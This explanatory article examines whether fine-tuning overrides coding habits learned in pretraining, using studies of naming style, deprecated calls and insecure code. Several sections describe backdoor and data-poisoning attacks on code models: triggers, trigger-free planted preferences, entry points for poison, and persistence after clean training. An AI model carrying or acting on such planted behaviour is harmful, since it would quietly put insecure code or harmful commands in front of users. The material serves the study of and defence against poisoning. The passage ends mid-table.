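# Whether fine-tuning can override coding habits learned in pretraining, and why poisoning in code models usually stays local

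## What do pretraining, fine-tuning and poisoning each do to a code model?

A code model is a large language model that reads and writes computer programs. Coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code run on code models. Developers train these models in a very long first stage on public text and code (pretraining), then in several shorter stages on chosen material (post-training). Along with the ability to program, a model picks up coding habits, which are choices it makes reliably when several valid ones exist. It may favour one style of variable name, repeatedly import the same library, or keep writing a database query in an unsafe way.

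People who adapt a model often want to change some of these habits, for instance to match a company's style guide. An attacker may want to plant a new one, usually through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. In both cases, it matters how much later training can change what the model learned earlier, and how far that change extends beyond the examples that caused it.

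### How a frequent pattern becomes a habit

In pretraining, the model sees a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, symbols and whitespace) and predicts the next one by giving every possible token a probability, P(next token | all tokens before it). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, ranks next-token prediction as the most widely used self-supervised training task.

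The code comes largely from public repositories. The first version of The Stack, an open dataset that the survey describes, held 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code in 358 programming languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data for Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early GitHub Copilot, came from 54 million GitHub repositories and amounted to 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering.

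Frequency matters so much because a model minimizes its average loss by matching the proportions in its data. Suppose that in some situation 80% of the files import library A and 20% import library B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. The loss does not depend on whether A suits the job or is safe.

Sampling then strengthens the preference. Most systems sample at a "temperature" T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A model that picks A 80% of the time at T = 1 picks it 91% of the time at T = 0.6 and 99.9% of the time at T = 0.2. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for one of their models when it had a single attempt at each problem. So a model can almost always make the same choice even where one human programmer in five would choose differently.

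How strongly a model favors a coding habit depends on how common that habit is in training code similar to the prompt, not in the whole corpus. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex prompts containing subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it could otherwise, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. A model that shows a bad habit may therefore still be able to write better code.

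Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, found habits of this sort in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The models used NumPy, a numerical library, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. For new projects that called for high performance, where Python is a poor fit, they still chose Python in 58% of cases and never chose Rust. Twist and colleagues infer that popularity in the training data is a likely cause, but they did not vary the data to check, and they name post-training as another candidate. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex reproduced known one-statement bugs up to twice as often as the known correct versions.

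### What the later stages optimise

Many code models start as general language models and then get a second round of next-token prediction on code. The survey calls this continual pretraining. Chen and colleagues called it fine-tuning, although it used 100 billion tokens, so the term alone is a poor guide to how much training a model received.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects inputs paired with desired outputs and trains the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss, usually counting only the output tokens. An SFT example raises the probability of the pattern it contains. Competing patterns become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, since no example marks them as wrong.

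Direct preference optimization (DPO) does supply that contrast. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens in favour of w. A pair could consist of two working programs that differ only in the habit a developer wants to change, which makes DPO a fairly direct tool for the purpose. Only the gap counts, however, and both probabilities can fall together.

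In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts, and a reward determines which become more likely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used a typical reward for software agents: 1 for resolving the issue, partial credit for a patch similar to the reference solution, and 0 for no patch. If the reward depends only on passing tests, two programs that both pass earn the same reward whatever their style, so RL does not directly encourage or discourage a habit the tests do not detect. RL also cannot penalise a behaviour that never occurs in the attempts.

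*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* tabulates the training of 23 code models. All of them had SFT, but only six had RL.

Any of these later stages can update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by r) and A (r by 4,096), and the model computes with W + BA. With r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1% as many. Because the original weights are unchanged, removing the addition restores the original model exactly. While the addition is in place, the old habit may or may not still surface.

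### Poison with a trigger and poison without one

The software-security organisation OWASP, in its risk entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, defines data poisoning as manipulating training data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and finds their vocabulary inconsistent. It reserves "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the data, while the victim runs the training. In "model poisoning", the attacker also controls the training and hands over the finished model.

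A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of its training examples contain a short added phrase, and in those the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions nearly every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, its accuracy is unchanged at about 0.88. In a coding agent, the trigger might be in a file the agent reads, and the planted behaviour might be a harmful command.

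Poison can also work without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch with four kinds of poison, three of which were backdoors. The fourth consisted of conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, and it could affect any user who asked about the subject. The equivalent in a code model would be a shifted preference for some package, which would affect everyone who leaves the choice of package open. Technically, this differs little from an ordinary coding habit, because both come from repetition in the training data and only the attacker's intention distinguishes them. Evidence about how hard habits are to override therefore also bears on this kind of poison.

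### Where the poison gets in

The pretraining corpus is the most exposed point, because anyone can publish on the web and nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for its periodic snapshots. The attacker can't control the training that follows, but may need to plant only a small amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports planting a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents each. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler to learn than writing a plausible vulnerability.

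Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and developers inspect them more closely, but they affect the model later and more directly. Outside contractors often supply the data, and an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this kind of attack less than that of web poisoning.

A third-party model may also be poisoned before a developer starts fine-tuning it. Developers often build on third-party weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's Composer 2, which starts from the Kimi K2.5 model. In their scenario, an attacker trains a backdoor into a model before releasing it, and a developer who is unaware of the backdoor then applies SFT and RL with clean data.

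### What it means to override a habit

Suppose a model tends to build database queries by pasting user input into the query text, which leaves them open to injection attacks. A company fine-tunes it on examples that pass the input separately, and afterwards the model writes safe queries on the company's test set. That result is consistent with three different outcomes.

- The old habit is gone. Neither a change of prompt nor a little further training brings it back any faster than it would appear in a model that never had it.
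- The old habit is suppressed but recoverable. The internal features behind it remain (representation persistence), and an unusual prompt or a short bout of unrelated training revives it.
- The new habit has replaced the old one only in the contexts the company trained on. The model writes safe queries in web applications like those in the examples and unsafe ones in a command-line script.

Testing on different kinds of program reveals the third outcome. To distinguish the first from the second, researchers must try to recover the old behavior and compare the results with those from a control model. A failed attempt shows only that the method they tried didn't work. Training can also remove things the developer wanted to keep, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

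The same ambiguity affects poisoning. Fendley and colleagues define the persistence of an attack as its success rate after some later change to the model, such as clean fine-tuning. A low rate after clean fine-tuning means the behaviour has become rare on the test inputs, but it may still be recoverable.

### What "local" can mean

A local effect is a change that appears only on inputs resembling the training examples that caused it. In poisoning research, "local" can refer to three separate claims.

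Poisoning may affect a model only on prompts that contain the trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on prompts without the trigger.

The effect of poisoning may instead be limited to a task or a type of vulnerability. A model that learned from poisoned examples to use weak encryption might be no worse at handling database queries. When fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to harmful answers on unrelated questions, researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the effect is not local in this sense.

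Or the effect may be invisible on general benchmarks, which doesn't mean that it affects few users. HumanEval, the test set that came with Codex, has 164 programming problems, averaging 7.7 unit tests each. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole. A preference planted without a trigger could therefore affect every user and leave the HumanEval score unchanged.

A model's benchmark score can also change sharply even when its backdoor responds only to the trigger. In the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested, with 30 billion parameters, none of 100 clean inputs set off the planted command at any point they checked during RL. Yet the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, had dropped from 33.7% before the backdoor was inserted to 6.7% after. The poison itself may not have caused the drop, since inserting the backdoor also meant training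 on ordinary agent transcripts, which could lower the score by itself.

### The measures

Take invented counts for a backdoored model, before and after clean fine-tuning:

| Test inputs | Number | Planted behaviour, before | Planted behaviour, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 164 | 30 |
| With a lookalike of the trigger | 200 | 6 | 2 |
| With neither | 200 | 1 | 0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Here it is 164/200, or 82%, and then falls to 15%. The false triggering rate is the same share among inputs without the trigger, here 0.5% and then 0%. Near-trigger accuracy, which Souly and colleagues report, is the share of inputs resembling triggered ones on which the model behaves normally, here 97% and then 99%. A high ASR with a low false triggering rate indicates a precise backdoor. In *Backdoors in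 Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe code in words, poisoning 0.1% of the training data gave an ASR above 80% in most settings, with a false triggering rate below 0.1%.

If a model shows the behaviour on none of 100 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ordinary coding ability has its own measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

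pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is then averaged over all problems. With 10 attempts of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The first two measures don't apply to poison without a trigger, because there is no untriggered input to compare with. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the planted preference than to its opposite, and compare the result with that of a model trained without the poison. Studies of planted vulnerabilities also need a clean model for comparison, because clean models sometimes write insecure code too.

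## Which coding habits has fine-tuning changed, and how completely?

### Naming style

JavaScript programmers mostly write variable names in camelCase (`userName`), while Python programmers mostly use snake_case (`user_name`). Both languages accept either style, and the program runs the same either way, so naming style is a good test of whether fine-tuning can change a habit.

In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, fine-tuned a model to switch from camelCase to snake_case in JavaScript. The model switched even after she had specifically told it to use camelCase. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes a social-media post in which she called the change very easy. Digital Trends reported the same result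 in July 2026. After this experiment, Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

This test was informal, and neither article names the model, describes the training examples or says what share of the names changed. A post from her employer that month, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model's weights, but it doesn't describe the naming test. The result shows that one person could reverse a naming preference in at least one model, but it gives no rate to compare with other studies.

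The result is plausible, though. A model that writes Python already knows snake_case, so fine-tuning only has to make it likely in a new place. Each example also contains many names, all of which train the model toward the same convention.

The failed instruction is harder to interpret because the articles don't show whether the training examples paired requests for camelCase with answers in snake_case. If they did, the model was trained to ignore that particular request. The finding would be broader if the examples never mentioned a naming style, because the new habit would then have been strong enough to override a direct request.

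A fuller test would also look at names that the programmer can't choose. For example, JavaScript code that calls the built-in browser function `getElementById` will fail if it spells the name `get_element_by_id`. If the fine-tuned model left such names alone, it learned a rule about new variables, but if it changed them too, the training damaged its ability to write working JavaScript. The test would also have the model continue a file that already uses camelCase throughout, since surrounding code can have a large effect on what a model writes, as research on library calls has measured.

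### Deprecated library calls

When developers replace a function in a library, they usually mark the old one as deprecated first, which means that it still works for now but programmers should stop using it. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, has twice replaced its function for solving least-squares problems. `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021. Old code stays online, so a model trained on public repositories can learn all three.

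In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models use deprecated calls instead of their replacements. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated calls and replacements from eight Python libraries, then found 9,022 functions in public repositories that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each function off just before the line containing the call and had seven models write the next line.

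Each model's deprecated usage rate is D / (D + R), where D is the number of completions with the deprecated call and R is the number with its replacement. The rate excludes completions that used neither call.

| Model | Deprecated rate in outdated code | Deprecated rate in current code | Share of all completions that used either call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
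| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 9.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 13.2% |

These models are old and most are small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the two middle columns still matters. With no change to its weights, CodeGen 6B chose the deprecated call in 90% of the counted cases when the surrounding code was outdated and in 11% when that code was current. Someone who tested a model on outdated code before fine-tuning and on current code afterwards could therefore record a large improvement even if the training had no effect.

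The last column is a reason for caution. Most completions used some other call altogether, so the 90% for CodeGen 6B amounts to about 19% of all its completions for outdated code. The deprecated call is also not always a mistake, because a project that depends on an old version of PyTorch may not have `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues also added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each call. On average, the deprecated call was more probable in outdated code and the replacement was more probable in current code, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. The models had learned both calls and used the context to choose between them.

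Wang and colleagues compared the variable and function names around each deprecated call with those around its replacement. They divided the number of names the two groups shared by the total number of distinct names across the two groups. The average was 0.266, so old and new calls tend to appear in rather different code.

When outdated and up-to-date code look alike, a model has fewer cues for telling them apart. PyTorch moved many linear-algebra functions into a new package in 2021 without changing how programmers use them, and the models' deprecated rates for PyTorch were roughly 50% to 70%. For NumPy, where the contexts shared fewer names, the rates were below 20%. Wang and colleagues see a general relationship between similar contexts and higher deprecated rates, but eight libraries are weak evidence for it, and the plotting library seaborn had rates of 20% to 60% despite having the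 least similar contexts. The library rates also seem to pool both kinds of prompt. Only 16% of the NumPy prompts came from outdated code, against 42% for PyTorch, which alone would produce some of the difference between their rates.

As with other coding habits, models probably use outdated functions because these appear often in the training data. Wang and colleagues could not inspect most of that data, so they point to the 9,022 outdated functions they found in public repositories. They also cite earlier research in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls. A larger model doesn't solve this. Among the three CodeGen models, the smallest had the lowest deprecated rate in both kinds of code.

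One of their remedies needs no training. When a completion contains a deprecated call, a program overwrites the call with its replacement and lets the model write the rest of the line, including the arguments. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated completions for every open model, so these models could often finish the line correctly once the new name was in place. Adding a note to the prompt telling the model to use the new call worked much less well. The overwriting method needs an up-to-date list of replacements, and it can't help with a habit that isn't tied to a particular name.

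### How a change can look complete when it isn't

Wang and colleagues' comparison of log probabilities suggests a useful way to describe a habit. Define the margin m as the log-odds of the old call against the new one:

m = log P(old call) − log P(new call)

If the model always chooses either the old call or the new one, the probability of the old call is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The two calls are equally likely when the margin is 0, and the old call is more likely when it is positive.

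Take an invented model that starts with a margin of 3 everywhere. A company fine-tunes it on examples from its web applications.

| Context | Margin before | Margin after | Old call before | Old call after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code like the training examples | 3 | −2 | 95% | 12% |
| All other code | 3 | 2.5 | 95% | 92% |

If the company tests the model on more of its web applications, it will find that use of the old call has fallen from 95% to 12% and report success. But if only a tenth of what its programmers write resembles those applications, the model will still choose the old call about 84% of the time in ordinary use.

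The way the model picks its output can hide even more of the training's effect. Wang and colleagues always took the most probable token at each step. In this example, training moved the margin in both the trained contexts and the others, but their method would give the old call in 0% of the former and 100% of the latter, so training would seem to have worked perfectly in the trained contexts and done nothing elsewhere. Sampling at temperature T divides the margin by T, so at a temperature of 0.5 the old call's probability goes from 12% to about 2% in the trained contexts and from 92% to about 99% in the others.

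Percentages can also make a side effect look smaller than it is. Moving the margin from 3 to 2.5 lowers the rate by only three percentage points, but the same shift would take a model with no preference from 50% to 38%. A study that finds almost no change outside the trained contexts may have looked at habits that were too strong for a small shift to show.

The choice of training examples therefore matters. The models Wang and colleagues tested already used the replacement for a deprecated call 82% to 91% of the time in the kind of code found in well-maintained projects, which is where a developer trying to remove deprecated calls would naturally look for examples. The old calls come up mainly in older code, so I expect a training set to work better if it includes new calls surrounded by older code, at least where the project's library version supports them. Wang and colleagues did not test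 this.

### Training a model to follow the documentation

A developer can also put the relevant documentation in the prompt and train the model to use it. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *ReCode* because models often stick to what they learned in pretraining even when the prompt describes a newer version of a library.

The training data came from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. For each update, GPT-4 wrote two pieces of code that did the same job, one with the old version of the function and one with the new, and human experts checked them. In each of the about 2,000 resulting training items, the model receives the update note, the target version and the old code, and has to write the new code.

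Wu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each item, and a program scores them. An attempt earns 1 point for following the required output format and loses 1 point otherwise. Code with a syntax error then gets −2. Any other code gets

3.5 × s − 1.5

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text matches the reference answer. Code with a similarity of 0.9 gets 1.65 points, and code with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.25.

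The researchers chose not to reward passing tests, because they wanted to teach migration to the new version and not correctness in general. Rewarding passing tests would also have given old and new calls the same reward wherever both still work.

Rewarding similarity made a large difference. One of the two training algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the reward counts only exact matches and all eight attempts contain a small mistake, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that item. With a similarity score, the closest attempt still scores above average. In a comparison on one model, the similarity reward with a syntax check improved the results by 7.4 percentage points, while the exact-match reward with the same check improved them by only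 1.1. Rewarding the format alone made the model slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 programming tasks, after removing some faulty ones. Its updates to library functions are invented, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. The tasks also require the model to solve a new problem, instead of rewriting old code as in training. They checked for side effects with HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests. The table gives the share of problems solved, with one attempt per problem on CodeUpdateArena. DAPO is a modified form of GRPO.

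| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| | SFT | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| | RL with GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| | RL with DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| | SFT | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| | RL with GRPO | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| | RL with DAPO | 63.6% | 68.9% |

Reinforcement learning helped both models. The best version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outscored a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model without this training, which solved 78.2%. Supervised fine-tuning helped one model a little and made the other worse, so what the models learned from rewriting old code with that method didn't transfer well to new problems.

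SFT also damaged general coding more than reinforcement learning did. The size of the Qwen model's drop on HumanEval+ after SFT is uncertain, because its scores imply 13.9 points but Wu and colleagues report 11.7. Either drop is much larger than the 2.1-point gain on the target task. The drops after reinforcement learning amount to between three and six of the 164 problems, so chance could account for some of them.

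But Wu and colleagues supplied the update in the prompt in every CodeUpdateArena test, so they measured the margin only with the documentation present. The results show that the models got better at using documentation, but not what they do without it. A model has no other way of knowing about the invented updates. With a real library, a ReCode model might well go back to the deprecated call without the documentation.

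That may be enough for a developer if a coding tool can reliably find the right page of documentation and put it in the prompt, but it is not the same as changing the habit.

### Editing the preference itself

Model editing tries to change the habit directly. It makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights to replace one piece of knowledge, so that the model uses the new call without a reminder.

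*Lightweight Model Editing for LLMs to Correct Deprecated API Recommendations* (2025) compares ten such techniques on three code models, using more than 70 deprecated calls from eight Python libraries. The best at producing the current call was AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that puts more of its trainable parameters in the parts of the model where they help most. Its weakness was specificity, as edits meant for one call also changed unrelated model behaviour.

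The study then tests a modified version, AdaLoRA-L, which first estimates which layers matter for library calls in general and which matter mainly for the call being edited. It edits only the second group. This improved specificity considerably, and the other measures stayed about the same.

The number of weights that training changes is a poor guide to how local its effects will be. AdaLoRA trains few parameters and each edit has a narrow purpose, yet its effects spread until the researchers restricted which layers it could change. To be useful in practice, the layer restriction also has to work for many calls at once, because a library such as TensorFlow deprecates dozens of functions over a few years. Wang and colleagues collected 57 pairs from TensorFlow alone.

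### Insecure patterns

Insecure code is harder to correct than a deprecated call, because there is often no single wrong name to replace. Whether a database query is safe may depend on where one of its values came from, perhaps twenty lines earlier. Training the habit away requires examples that isolate the difference between safe and unsafe code.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization to train models to write more secure code. A stronger model writes the training pairs, each with an insecure program, a secure one, and an explanation of the flaw. Ordinary preference training compares whole programs, so if they are 300 tokens long and the fix involves ten, most of the compared tokens have nothing to do with security. The localized method applies the preference loss only to the security-related tokens and adds a second loss term to preserve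 the general quality of the code.

The study reports substantially less insecure code and better code overall, but found an ordinary preference method ineffective for this task. These results fit the account of habits as margins between competing options. Training on the pairs makes the insecure option less likely at the point where the model chooses it, and the rest of the program provides the context for applying the change. As with deprecated calls, the improvement may depend on how closely later programs resemble the pairs.

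*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code LLMs* (2025) measures how much of the habit of writing insecure code remains after fine-tuning with seven methods that train only a small number of parameters. For CodeGen2 16B, a model from 2023, the best method raised the share of secure code from 67.28% to 80.86%, and a better choice of sampling temperature raised it further to 87.65%.

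| CodeGen2 16B | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.28% | 32.72% |
| After fine-tuning | 80.86% | 19.14% |
| With tuned sampling as well | 87.65% | 12.35% |

Fine-tuning thus removed about two-fifths of the insecure code. Together with the change in sampling, it removed a little over three-fifths.

The best method was prompt tuning, which doesn't change the model's original weights. It learns a short series of numerical vectors and places them before the user's prompt, where they act somewhat like an instruction that no one could write in words. Removing the vectors restores the original model, including all its insecure habits. The original weights could therefore already produce much more secure code than they did by default, just as Wang and colleagues' models could use a replacement call once its name was in place. The study also tested the methods against a poisoning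 attack on code models and found that prompt tuning and the closely related prefix tuning made the models more resistant to it.

A third of the total gain came from adjusting the sampling temperature, which involves no training. A lower temperature makes the most likely option even more likely, so it improves security when that option is secure and harms it when that option is insecure. The best temperature therefore depends on the mix of cases, and one that worked on one set of tests may not work on another.

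Even the best result leaves about one program in eight insecure. If a programmer asks for ten pieces of code as risky as the test cases, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are secure is about 2% for the original model, 12% after fine-tuning, and 27% with tuned sampling as well. A newer model may write insecure code less often to begin with, but a habit that survives in a small share of cases will still turn up regularly in a large project.

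## Does fine-tuning erase an old habit or only suppress it?

Full fine-tuning changes the model's original weights, so it can't be undone by deleting a few vectors, as prompt tuning can. You also can't tell from the model's ordinary output whether the old habit is gone or the features behind it survive (representation persistence).

### How researchers look for a hidden habit

Probing tests what information a language model's layers carry. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record them and train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from them, such as whether a piece of code uses an old version of a library. If the classifier works on code it wasn't trained on, the layer carries that information. But the model may not use the information, which may come straight from the input. Outdated code can be recognized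 from its text, so a probe might succeed even on a model that never preferred old calls.

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the model on the old behaviour and count the steps until it returns. A quick return suggests that some of the old habit survived fine-tuning, though capable models also learn many new behaviours quickly.

Researchers can test for memorised text with extraction, where they give the model the beginning of a passage from its pretraining data and check whether it continues word for word. If the continuation is too specific to guess, a match means the text is still stored in the weights. A failure is much weaker evidence that the text is gone, because a longer or different prompt might have produced it.

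Comparing the weights before and after training gives the most exact measurement but the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows in advance which weights produce a given habit. A tiny change to a few weights can reverse a behaviour, while a large change elsewhere may leave it unchanged.

### The thin-layer view

On one view, fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer of control over abilities that the model learned in pretraining and still has. The early controlled evidence comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which studied models small enough that the researchers could control everything the models learned.

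In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a small model learned in pretraining to count how often certain letters, mostly a, appear in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one. They call this kind of small addition a wrapper.

If the model had seen little b-counting in pretraining, fine-tuning it to count b's soon made it worse at counting a's. Yet after fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each weight update), removing 5 to 15 neurons improved its counting of a's and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations. The neuron removal is stronger evidence than the probe that the old ability survived, because it changed what the model did.

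The researchers also retrained the models to count a. Where pretraining had included plenty of b-counting, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. Where it had included very little, the return took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned only to count b in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and managed it only at the higher of two learning rates. The saving can be written as

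saving = 1 − (steps for the fine-tuned model) / (steps for the comparison model)

which gives 78% to 98% in the fast cases but only 33% in the slow one. The higher learning rate also did more damage to the old ability, according to the probes. Even in these toy models, then, how much survived depended on how the researchers trained them.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists often before retraining, one of them in 69% of its stories. The fairest comparison uses the method that had cut twists to 12%, because the control also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, these models wrote twists in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on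 the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control.

All but one of the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

### How little information it takes

The thin-layer view is related to the better-known superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format or style to use. Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or said how small a change had to be to count as superficial.

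Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measurement. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program contains whatever is needed to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or LoRA weights, compressed where possible. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

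Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many and kept the shortest they found for each score. The lengths they report are therefore upper limits on the true minimum. Before adaptation, none of their three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

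But the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, to reach its best GSM8K score. After the model's developers had post-trained it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. They acknowledge that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

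They didn't test any coding tasks, but many coding habits can be described briefly. For example, "use snake_case" is 14 characters, or 112 bits. But a short description may not be enough, as Wang and colleagues found with their notes about new library calls.

More importantly, the measure captures how much information it takes to get a behaviour out of a model, but not what happened to the behaviour it displaced. Researchers could apply it to the displaced behaviour by looking for the shortest program that restores an old habit in a fine-tuned model and comparing its length with that of the program a model without the habit would need. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest something similar for measuring whether releasing a model's weights makes unsafe abilities easier to reach.

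### What survives inside code models

Some of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from old, very small code models. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 12-layer models on five tasks, including code search and code generation. For each layer, they measured the distances between activations for many pairs of inputs before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that inputs with similar activations before fine-tuning still have similar activations afterward.

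Only the top two layers changed substantially. The lower and middle layers still carried basic information, such as whether a token is a keyword or an operator and how the syntax fits together. Shi and colleagues then froze the lower layers during fine-tuning and found that the models could learn new tasks without changing most of their layers. Freezing up to five layers often improved performance slightly, freezing up to nine barely hurt it, and freezing ten or more caused a significant drop.

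Coding habits, though, may be less protected than knowledge of Java syntax. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, found that the last layers were best for predicting which common variable name fits a piece of code, while the middle layers were usually best for syntax. If that also holds for naming style, the habit depends on the layers that fine-tuning changes most. They also found that fine-tuning removed more information when the task was to classify code, for instance as defective or not, than when it was to generate text or code. Classification requires less of that information because the model only has to output a label.

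Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, used extraction instead. They took 1,000 passages of Java that each appeared more than three times in the pretraining data of StarCoder2, an open code model. They gave the model 100 to 250 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs (full passes) on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test.

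| StarCoder2 | Before, 100-token prompt | After, 100-token prompt | Before, 250-token prompt | After, 250-token prompt |
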